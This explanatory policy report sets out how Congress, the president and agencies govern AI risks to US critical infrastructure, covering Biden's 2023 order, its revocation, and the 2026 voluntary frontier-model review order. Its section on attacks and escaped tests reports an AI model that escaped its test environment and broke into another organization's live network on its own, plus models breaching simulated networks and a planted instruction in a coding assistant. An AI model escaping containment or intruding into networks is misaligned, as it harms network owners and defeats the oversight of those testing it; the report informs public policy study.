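# Legislative and Executive Roles in Governing AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure

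## What Congress, the president and agencies can each do about AI and critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a country cannot lose without serious harm to its security, its economy, or the health and safety of its people. It includes the power grid, drinking water, hospitals and banks. Software runs much of this infrastructure, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become very good at finding flaws in software and using them to break in. In the United States, Congress can respond by passing laws that bind private companies, and the president can respond by instructing federal agencies. An agency can bind a company only where Congress has authorized it to.

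### The sectors and their lead agencies

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, found in the U.S. Code under the heading *Critical infrastructures protection*, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. This definition is broad, and officials struggled to turn it into a list. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a federal database that grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, with petting zoos and water parks among them. By May 2021, a stricter list that Congress had ordered in 2007 held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier.

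Most policy works by sector. Each of the 16 sectors has at least one lead agency, officially called a sector risk management agency. The assignments below come from a memorandum President Biden signed in April 2024, which the White House summarized in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
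| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Water and wastewater |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Homeland Security, with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Homeland Security, with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |

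The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, coordinates federal work to protect critical infrastructure. A lead agency shares information, offers help and convenes meetings, but it can give orders only if a statute separately allows it. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so, as the Congressional Research Service points out, federal plans often depend on whether those companies are willing to spend money on security and report break-ins that may embarrass them.

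### The argument over adding AI to the list

Presidents draw up the list of critical infrastructure sectors. President Clinton issued the first modern directive in 1998, and Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden each issued their own. Congress has regulated only the procedure for revising the list. Under the U.S. Code section on *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, the secretary of homeland security must review the list at least every five years and recommend any changes. The president then has 180 days to decide and must explain the decision to Congress, and the government must publish any designation in the Federal Register. President Trump ordered a separate review of infrastructure policy in March 2025, also with a 180-day deadline. Hinchman (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office, that no changes had become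 public by May 2026.

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to use this power for AI. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* applies a four-part test that CISA had earlier proposed for new sectors: the assets must form a coherent group, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and the sector must stand to gain from coordination. The proposed sector would include AI models, the data centers and chips they run on, and the services that deliver them. The paper's main argument is that a handful of companies build the models on which hospitals, banks and utilities increasingly rely, so a flaw in one model could affect many sectors at once. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) had proposed in June to designate only AI data centers as a seventeenth sector.

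CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, disagrees. *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, a GovCIO Media article, reports that he described AI as something that infrastructure produces and supports, though he granted that the data centers and communications networks behind it are "probably critical." He also wants CISA to focus more on particular assets whose loss would do the most harm, and less on whole industries. Both sides accept that data centers matter, but they disagree about the models themselves.

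Former officials raised more practical doubts in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted that departments would fight over which of them would lead, and recalled that advocates for space systems had sought their own designation without success. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management center, expected the big AI developers to receive the status eventually but warned that the existing 16 sectors function very unevenly.

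A designation would give AI companies free incident response, security software and threat intelligence, but it would not by itself require them to do anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation implicitly acknowledges this by separately asking Congress to empower the executive branch to set security baselines for AI infrastructure.

### Five instruments and one water company

The difference between helping a company and commanding it is clearest from the company's perspective, such as that of a private firm that supplies drinking water to 20,000 people.

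Congress can pass laws that bind infrastructure operators directly. The Safe Drinking Water Act covers nearly 144,000 water systems, whether a town or a company owns them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), any system that serves the same homes all year and supplies more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its computers and automated controls. It must also write an emergency plan, certify to the EPA that it has done this work, and repeat the review every five years. These steps are optional for systems that serve fewer people. Congress has not specified which defenses the larger systems must install.

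A regulation, or rule, can supply that sort of detail. An agency issues it, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments, and companies must obey it much as they would a statute. But the agency can act only within its delegated authority, the power that Congress has given the executive by statute. In March 2023, the EPA issued a memorandum telling states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Opponents sued, arguing that the EPA had skipped the required procedure and stretched the inspection power beyond what the statute allowed, and the agency withdrew the memorandum that October. Hinchman testified that when auditors later asked the EPA to examine its powers, it found significant limits on what it could do about wastewater plants and small drinking water systems.

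An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. A president could use one to tell the EPA to put water cybersecurity first, or to tell CISA to offer the firm a free inspection. The president could not use one to make the firm replace an old pump controller unless a statute already gave the president or an agency the power to require that. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 to deal with the most capable AI models, also consists of directions to agencies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

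The water firm may join or leave a voluntary framework without legal penalty. One such framework is ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils in which infrastructure operators and officials share threat information. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), CISA launched it at the end of June 2026 to replace a forum that the Department of Homeland Security had disbanded the year before. The old forum gave members some legal protection for speaking frankly. The new charter omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, so a cautious company has a reason to say little or stay away.

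Voluntary help also costs the government money. Hinchman noted that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut about 65 percent from the CISA program that works with infrastructure owners.

### How far a president can go without Congress

A president who wants to do more than instruct agencies needs a legal basis, and courts still judge claims of presidential power by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he lacked the power. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which has become the usual test, sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done about the subject.

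Presidential power is greatest where Congress has authorized the act. For example, if attackers used AI to break into the power grid's control systems, the president could declare a grid security emergency under a law Congress has already passed. The secretary of energy could then order grid operators to take emergency measures, and an operator who refused would be defying Congress as well as the president.

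When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in what Justice Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where the legality of the action may depend on events as much as on legal theory. A presidential order requiring AI developers to submit every new model for government testing before release would fall in that zone if no statute authorized or prohibited it. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem because it sets up a voluntary arrangement for early government access to models.

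Presidential power is weakest when a president acts against the will of Congress. Justice Jackson put Truman's seizure of the steel mills in this category because Congress had already set other ways for the government to take over private property. An order excusing water companies from their risk assessments if they let AI run their pumps would also belong here, because Congress requires the assessments and a president cannot cancel a duty set by statute.

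### Attacks, failures and escaped tests

Concern about attacks grew in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from full public release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that models were finding them in single and double digits a year earlier. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reports that infrastructure operators have been trying to get access to the model so they can find their own flaws before attackers do. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos was the first model to get through a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

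On December 1 the UK government's AI Security Institute published the results of a harder test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and in which the testers had planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's abilities, but weaker evidence of what a criminal with the public version could do to a well-guarded utility. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five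 hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless took it as a reason for organizations to reassess their resilience now.

Attackers are already using AI. In August US agencies warned of an "active threat" from hackers preparing AI-generated scripts against a common type of Siemens controller, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries, as Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. On December 5 the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It named neither the attackers nor the agencies they had targeted, Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, but CISA had said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving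 automated AI tools. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cautions that AI mainly makes attacks faster and cheaper, and that moderately skilled attackers gain more from it than the best state hackers do. Cheaper attacks can reach small water systems that were once not worth the trouble, and Congress does not require the smallest of these systems to do a risk assessment.

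The AI that operators use can also harm infrastructure. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* calls AI integral to how the energy sector plans, runs and defends its systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a warning from the department's researchers that large general-purpose models can give unpredictable answers. It also cites a review of 74 studies in which people checked a machine's advice less carefully once they had it. AI-written code can introduce errors too. The law firm Pillsbury summarized a House hearing in June 2026 and recorded the argument that even if such code is safer line by line, the total number of flaws can still rise because there is so much more code. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error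 stopped them from running. So far the evidence for these risks consists more of warnings and near misses than of actual failures at power stations or waterworks.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, have also broken into networks during tests that their developers meant to contain. In July 2026, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use, a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and entered another organization's live network. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier AI as the Attacker*, the model carried out the whole intrusion on its own. OpenAI has since reported in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that, in the company's own tests, its next model was better than its predecessor at staying within the limits it was given.

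## The 2023 Biden order and its revocation in 2025

President Biden tried to prepare the government for such dangers more than two years before the incidents of 2026. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, and section 4.3 dealt with AI in critical infrastructure. The order also covered other subjects, including workers' rights and privacy. President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025.

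### Reports on the largest training runs

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models." These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The example about software flaws closely matches what worried officials about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

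Because nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained and tested, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and computing power. At that rate, a training run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

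Developers had to tell the government what models they were training or planning to train, who held the finished models' weights (their learned parameters), and how they were protecting the training and the weights from theft and sabotage. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software exploits and the possibility that a model could copy itself. Developers only had to report this information, and the order gave officials no power to delay or block a release.

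Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. The Commerce Department explained the legal reasoning in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. The act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," including for studies of whether industry can support the national defense, a term that covers homeland security. Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and that the armed forces will need the most capable models to keep up with other countries. It concluded that the government must know whether American companies are producing such models, whether the models work reliably, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also argued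 that the government needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities to prepare for enemies who use such models themselves. Most of this resembles an ordinary survey of a defense industry, but requiring those test results is closer to safety regulation, and its legal basis is the easiest to attack.

Commerce used the power at least once, on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule would have required companies to notify Commerce every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. Commerce would have kept the answers confidential.

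The Commerce Department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them wealthy, and to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If all 15 qualified, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The department said the threshold of 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," though it expected the number of companies covered to grow.

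*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. These thresholds measure how much computing a developer has used, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Commerce stopped taking comments on October 11, 2024, and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

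The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. For this, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

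### From risk assessments toward mandatory guidelines

Section 4.3 required the lead agency for each critical infrastructure sector to assess, within 90 days and every year after that, how AI could make the sector more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. Within 180 days, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to write AI safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, drawing on a voluntary risk framework that NIST had published in January 2023. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the president's national security adviser and budget director had to coordinate work by agencies to "take steps" toward making all or part of the guidelines mandatory.

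The last instruction was the most ambitious, but agencies could carry it out only where a statute let them, and the EPA withdrew its water cybersecurity memorandum the same month Biden signed the order. The order also gave no such instruction to the independent regulatory agencies, over which Congress has limited the president's control. These include the federal regulators of the power grid, nuclear plants and communications networks. Biden only "encouraged" them to consider mandates of their own.

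The order also gave the Treasury 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI-related cyber risks. The Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether models could produce threats to critical infrastructure, and DHS and the Department of Defense were each to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Biden also told DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee with members from companies, universities and government. DHS (2024) announced the board at the end of April 2024, saying that it would advise the secretary on the security and resilience of infrastructure that uses AI.

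DHS published the guidelines on April 29, 2024, meeting the order's deadline, MeriTalk reported. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that they built on earlier advice from the intelligence agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence partners. The guidelines covered attacks that use AI, attacks on operators' own AI systems, and failures of those systems. For example, a water company that used AI to control its pumps would need to consider a criminal using AI to write convincing emails to its staff, an intruder feeding the pump system false data, and the system making mistakes because it was badly designed.

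The second major product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which DHS released on November 14, 2024, nine days after Trump won the presidential election and about two months before Biden left office. It made recommendations for five groups, including cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, considered it more targeted and practical than earlier federal guidance. But Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes all the responsibilities as voluntary. Boak (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, quoted Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas calling the framework "a living document" that would change with the industry.

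The 240-day period for moving toward mandatory guidelines ended around December 25, 2024. A week earlier, federal auditors still described the guidelines as steps that operators "can follow."

### What the auditors found in the sector assessments

Those auditors worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the first round of sector risk assessments. Nine lead agencies had submitted 17 assessments to DHS in January 2024, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO drew up six steps a sound assessment should include and checked each document against them.

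| Step | Assessments that fully completed it, out of 17 | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks | 0 | 16 were incomplete and 1 did not address the step |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 did not address the step |
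| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 were incomplete and 10 did not address the step |

The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and many possible protections, such as backup systems and "kill switches" for AI that an attacker had compromised. But only one assessment estimated how likely any of the dangers were. Without such an estimate, a water official could not tell whether to spend money first on preventing an AI system from misreading a chlorine sensor or on preventing staff from falling for an AI-written email. Some gaps were more basic. One assessment said there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not say what they were.

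Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data about a fast-changing technology. Most also said they had followed DHS's template, which omitted likelihood, level of risk and how protections matched risks. Much of the failure therefore came from DHS's instructions. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS accepted the criticism and promised further guidance by March 31, 2025.

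GAO did not publish the assessments or say which sectors had done badly, because the information could be sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the electricity assessment, for example, was better than the one for dams. The audit also measured the quality of paperwork after one hurried round, not whether any power station or hospital had become safer.

### What ended on January 20, 2025, and what did not

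Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with a single line in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 presidential actions in all. This ended Biden's instructions but did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done to carry them out. Trump told two of his policy advisers to review that work and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

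Three days later he gave more specific directions for AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to review all agency policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant companies every available exemption in the meantime.

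| Biden's instruction | Position on January 20, 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports on large models and clusters | Commerce had conducted a survey and proposed a quarterly rule | The instruction ended and the rule never took effect |
| Collect reports on foreign cloud customers | Commerce had proposed a rule | The instruction ended, but the 2015 emergency stayed in force |
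| Assess AI risks in each sector every year | Agencies had finished one round, and the next was due within days | The yearly AI duty ended |
| Write guidelines for operators | DHS had published them | Operators remained free to use or ignore them |
| Move toward making the guidelines mandatory | The deadline had passed without a mandate | The instruction ended |
| Set up the AI Safety and Security Board | The board had helped with the November framework | DHS closed it in March 2025 |
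| Develop guidance and tests for AI models | Commerce had an AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it and changed its focus |

The legal powers behind the order largely survived because Congress had created them. Commerce's power to survey companies comes from the Defense Production Act, and the department holds it under a 2012 order that Trump did not revoke. A president could therefore tell Commerce to send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law. Lead agencies must also still assess risks to their sectors under a defense law enacted in January 2021, although that law does not specifically require a yearly report on AI.

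Agencies can also stop work under a document that remains in place. Biden's April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure, which assigned the lead agencies, was not among the 78 actions. But DHS told GAO that it had paused work under the memorandum because of the infrastructure review that Trump ordered in March 2025. As a result, GAO's recommendation on AI risk assessments was still open in February 2026. DHS then expected to finish the work by March 31, 2027, two years after the date it had first promised.

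### The closed boards, the renamed institute and CISA's losses

The advisory boards closed in two stages, beginning on January 20, when the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, issued a memo ending all memberships on the department's advisory committees. According to Reuters, Huffman presented this as part of a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources." The memo also removed the outside members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major cyber incidents. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that the board was then investigating a Chinese hack of American telecommunications companies. Biden had created the board through a separate cybersecurity order, which Trump left in force.

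The committees were not all equally protected from abolition. With a letter of January 29, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a list showing whether each one rested on a statute, a presidential order or the department's own authority. For example, Congress had created the National Towing Safety Advisory Committee, so DHS could remove its members but could not abolish it. The AI Safety and Security Board had no such protection, and DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) closed it in March, citing another Trump order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy.

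The same notice ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which ANCHOR-CI replaced in 2026. Friedman (2025) reported in *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* that the official reason was that the council had "fulfilled its purpose." That is hard to reconcile with the department's launch of a replacement 15 months later.

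Soon after Biden signed his order, Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main AI testing body, inside NIST. NIST then reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it toward national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Commerce could do this on its own because no statute had created the institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift across federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The institute had been a limited check even under Biden because, as the report points out, the earlier agreements did not cover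 every leading developer or require the government to publish its test results.

CISA, which was supposed to coordinate the sector assessments, has lost about a third of its staff, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute sharply critical of the administration. *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson (D-MS)* (2026) puts the loss at more than 1,000 people since early 2025. The two figures are consistent, since CISA had roughly 3,000 employees at the start of that period.

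The $700 million cut that the Brennan Center cites would apply to all of CISA, while the 65 percent cut that Hinchman described would apply to only one of its programs. Both were White House proposals, and Congress decides how much CISA receives, but the staff have already left. Neither of Trump's January 2025 orders on Biden's AI policy called for these departures, so restoring Executive Order 14110 would not bring the staff back.

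### The case for the order and the case against it

Critics of the revocation worry mainly about lost expertise. The Brennan Center says that cuts at CISA and other agencies eliminated decades of knowledge about cyber threats, and that nearly all of CISA's senior career officials are gone. Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, argues that CISA is still the only federal agency with the skills and relationships to lead on AI threats to infrastructure, but that it is now much weaker. These critics are the administration's political opponents, and lost knowledge is harder to measure than departures. The interrupted telecommunications investigation is stronger evidence because it is a specific project that lost the people working on it.

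Critics also complain that Trump removed Biden's system without replacing it. That was largely true of frontier models until June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service says contains some similar tasks. Even Thompson, in the otherwise scathing *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Trump’s 3-Page Cyber Strategy* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), noted "an apparent extension of some Biden-era policies." But the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks in the new order includes neither yearly AI assessments for each sector nor a move toward mandatory guidelines for operators.

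The Trump administration mainly cited innovation and ideology to explain the revocation. Executive Order 14179 described Biden's policies as barriers to American AI and called for systems free of "engineered social agendas." The complaint about social agendas fits the Biden order's passages on equity and civil rights better than those on power plants and water systems. Neither of Trump's orders gave a specific reason for ending the infrastructure provisions.

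The claim that the order burdened innovation is weak if it refers only to the reporting rule, because two months of one employee's time is a trivial cost for a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The claim is more persuasive as a prediction of later burdens. Commerce expected the rule to cover more companies over time, and Biden had told agencies to work toward binding rules for infrastructure operators, many of which are much smaller than an AI developer. A small utility might have found those binding rules expensive, but no agency developed them far enough to show what they would have cost.

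The legal objection is more serious. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to keep the armed forces supplied, and opponents could fairly ask whether it lets the government demand quarterly safety reports on commercial software indefinitely. The act's wording on gathering information is broad, and Commerce had a reasonable argument that the military depends on these models. But no court tested that argument before Trump revoked the order.

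Defenders of the revocation can also point out that Congress never voted to make AI developers report their training runs or to make operators follow AI guidelines. Biden sought both through statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. The Brennan Center, though critical of Trump, also wants Congress to act, arguing that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them.

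## The 2026 order on voluntary review of frontier models

After revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration relied on agreements with individual developers to learn what their newest AI models could do. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a common procedure. The developer of a "covered frontier model," one whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold, may let the government examine it before release. The order also told agencies to strengthen their own cyber defenses and to create a clearinghouse for software flaws.

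### How 90 days became 30

The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump called off the signing, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026).

The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead departments must consult, and added an instruction to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

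Because the review is voluntary, a long one gives developers a reason not to take part, and a leading developer can produce its next model in less than 90 days. But a shorter review leaves less time to find dangerous abilities and fix them. The Congressional Research Service says the order could fall short if the review is too brief to identify the risks. The order does not explain the choice of 30 days.

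### From a classified test to early access

Suppose a developer is training a model that may be unusually good at breaking into networks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a procedure that would apply in this case.

1. **The government sets the test.** The Treasury, the Department of Defense and DHS develop classified benchmarks for a model's cyber abilities. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, and DHS acts through CISA. The NSA's director determines the threshold for a covered model after consulting CISA's director and two White House advisers, among others.
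2. **The developer asks whether its model qualifies.** It can do this while the model is still under development. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company has no guarantee of seeing the threshold.
3. **The government examines the model.** The developer may provide access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
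4. **Selected partners receive the model.** The developer and the government choose them together. A bank or power company on the list could use the model to find flaws in its own software before attackers got hold of the same tool.
5. **The developer releases the model more widely.** The order sets no date for this and requires no government approval.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order is also unclear about who runs the benchmarks. A White House fact sheet describes them as a process "against which industry may assess their models," which suggests developers could do some of the testing themselves.

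The NSA has the classified knowledge needed to judge hacking tools, but its role makes outside scrutiny harder. Commerce has much less influence, even though its testing body, CAISI, has the existing agreements with developers. The lead departments must consult Commerce when they design the system, but it is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

The order mentions access to the model but does not list anything else a developer should submit. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

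### The unpublished framework

The detailed terms are in a separate framework, which the White House said was complete by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed the finished version with companies, including Nvidia, on August 4. The officials did not plan to publish it, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

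The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it. The public did not know which models the framework covered or whether foreign governments could receive early access.

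There is a good argument for keeping the threshold secret. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a published test could help attackers learn which techniques worry the government most. The argument is much weaker for the rules on choosing partners or protecting a company's information, because officials could publish those rules without revealing any test questions.

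### What the clearinghouse does for operators

The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse, which the White House announced on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle addresses the problem that AI can now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March, the security company Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks became possible.

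Anyone who finds a flaw can report it through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software checks and ranks the reports and removes duplicates. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center may then work with the maker of the flawed software to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. The government also looks for flaws itself, using models such as Anthropic's Mythos, a senior official said in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

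A small water company might benefit without submitting a report. Many commercial products contain free, open-source code, and the company's pump controls may contain some that it does not know about. In 2021 hackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of this code, and the government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected software. Gold Eagle could tell the company which patch to install first, or how to isolate a controller that it cannot patch.

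The clearinghouse cannot make the software's manufacturer write the patch or the water company install it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the clearinghouse as mainly a way to coordinate. A company that discovers an intruder in its network must still report the incident through the normal channels.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may give some legal protection to companies that share information. It limits liability for sharing threat information and defensive measures, and protects against regulatory enforcement, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The firm advised companies to check whether the act covers everything they do through Gold Eagle. The act was due to expire on September 30, and the House approved an extension only to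 December 11 (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026). A cautious company might hesitate to base a long-term reporting program on protection that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

### What agencies had delivered

Most of the order's instructions had deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

| Task | Lead | Deadline in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
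| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | No public report required |
| Prioritize the defense of military information systems | Defense | July 2 | No public report required |
| Issue cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools | DHS, through CISA | July 2 | CISA issued a directive on June 10 |
| Form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 | The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14 and said it was already receiving reports |
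| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | No public report required |
| Develop classified benchmarks and a threshold | Treasury, Defense through the NSA, and DHS through CISA | August 1 | Results classified |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, Defense through the NSA, and DHS through CISA | August 1 | The White House said it met the deadline, but the text was still unpublished in mid-October |
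| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | No public report required |
| Prioritize prosecutions of AI-assisted hacking | Attorney general | None | Continuing duty |

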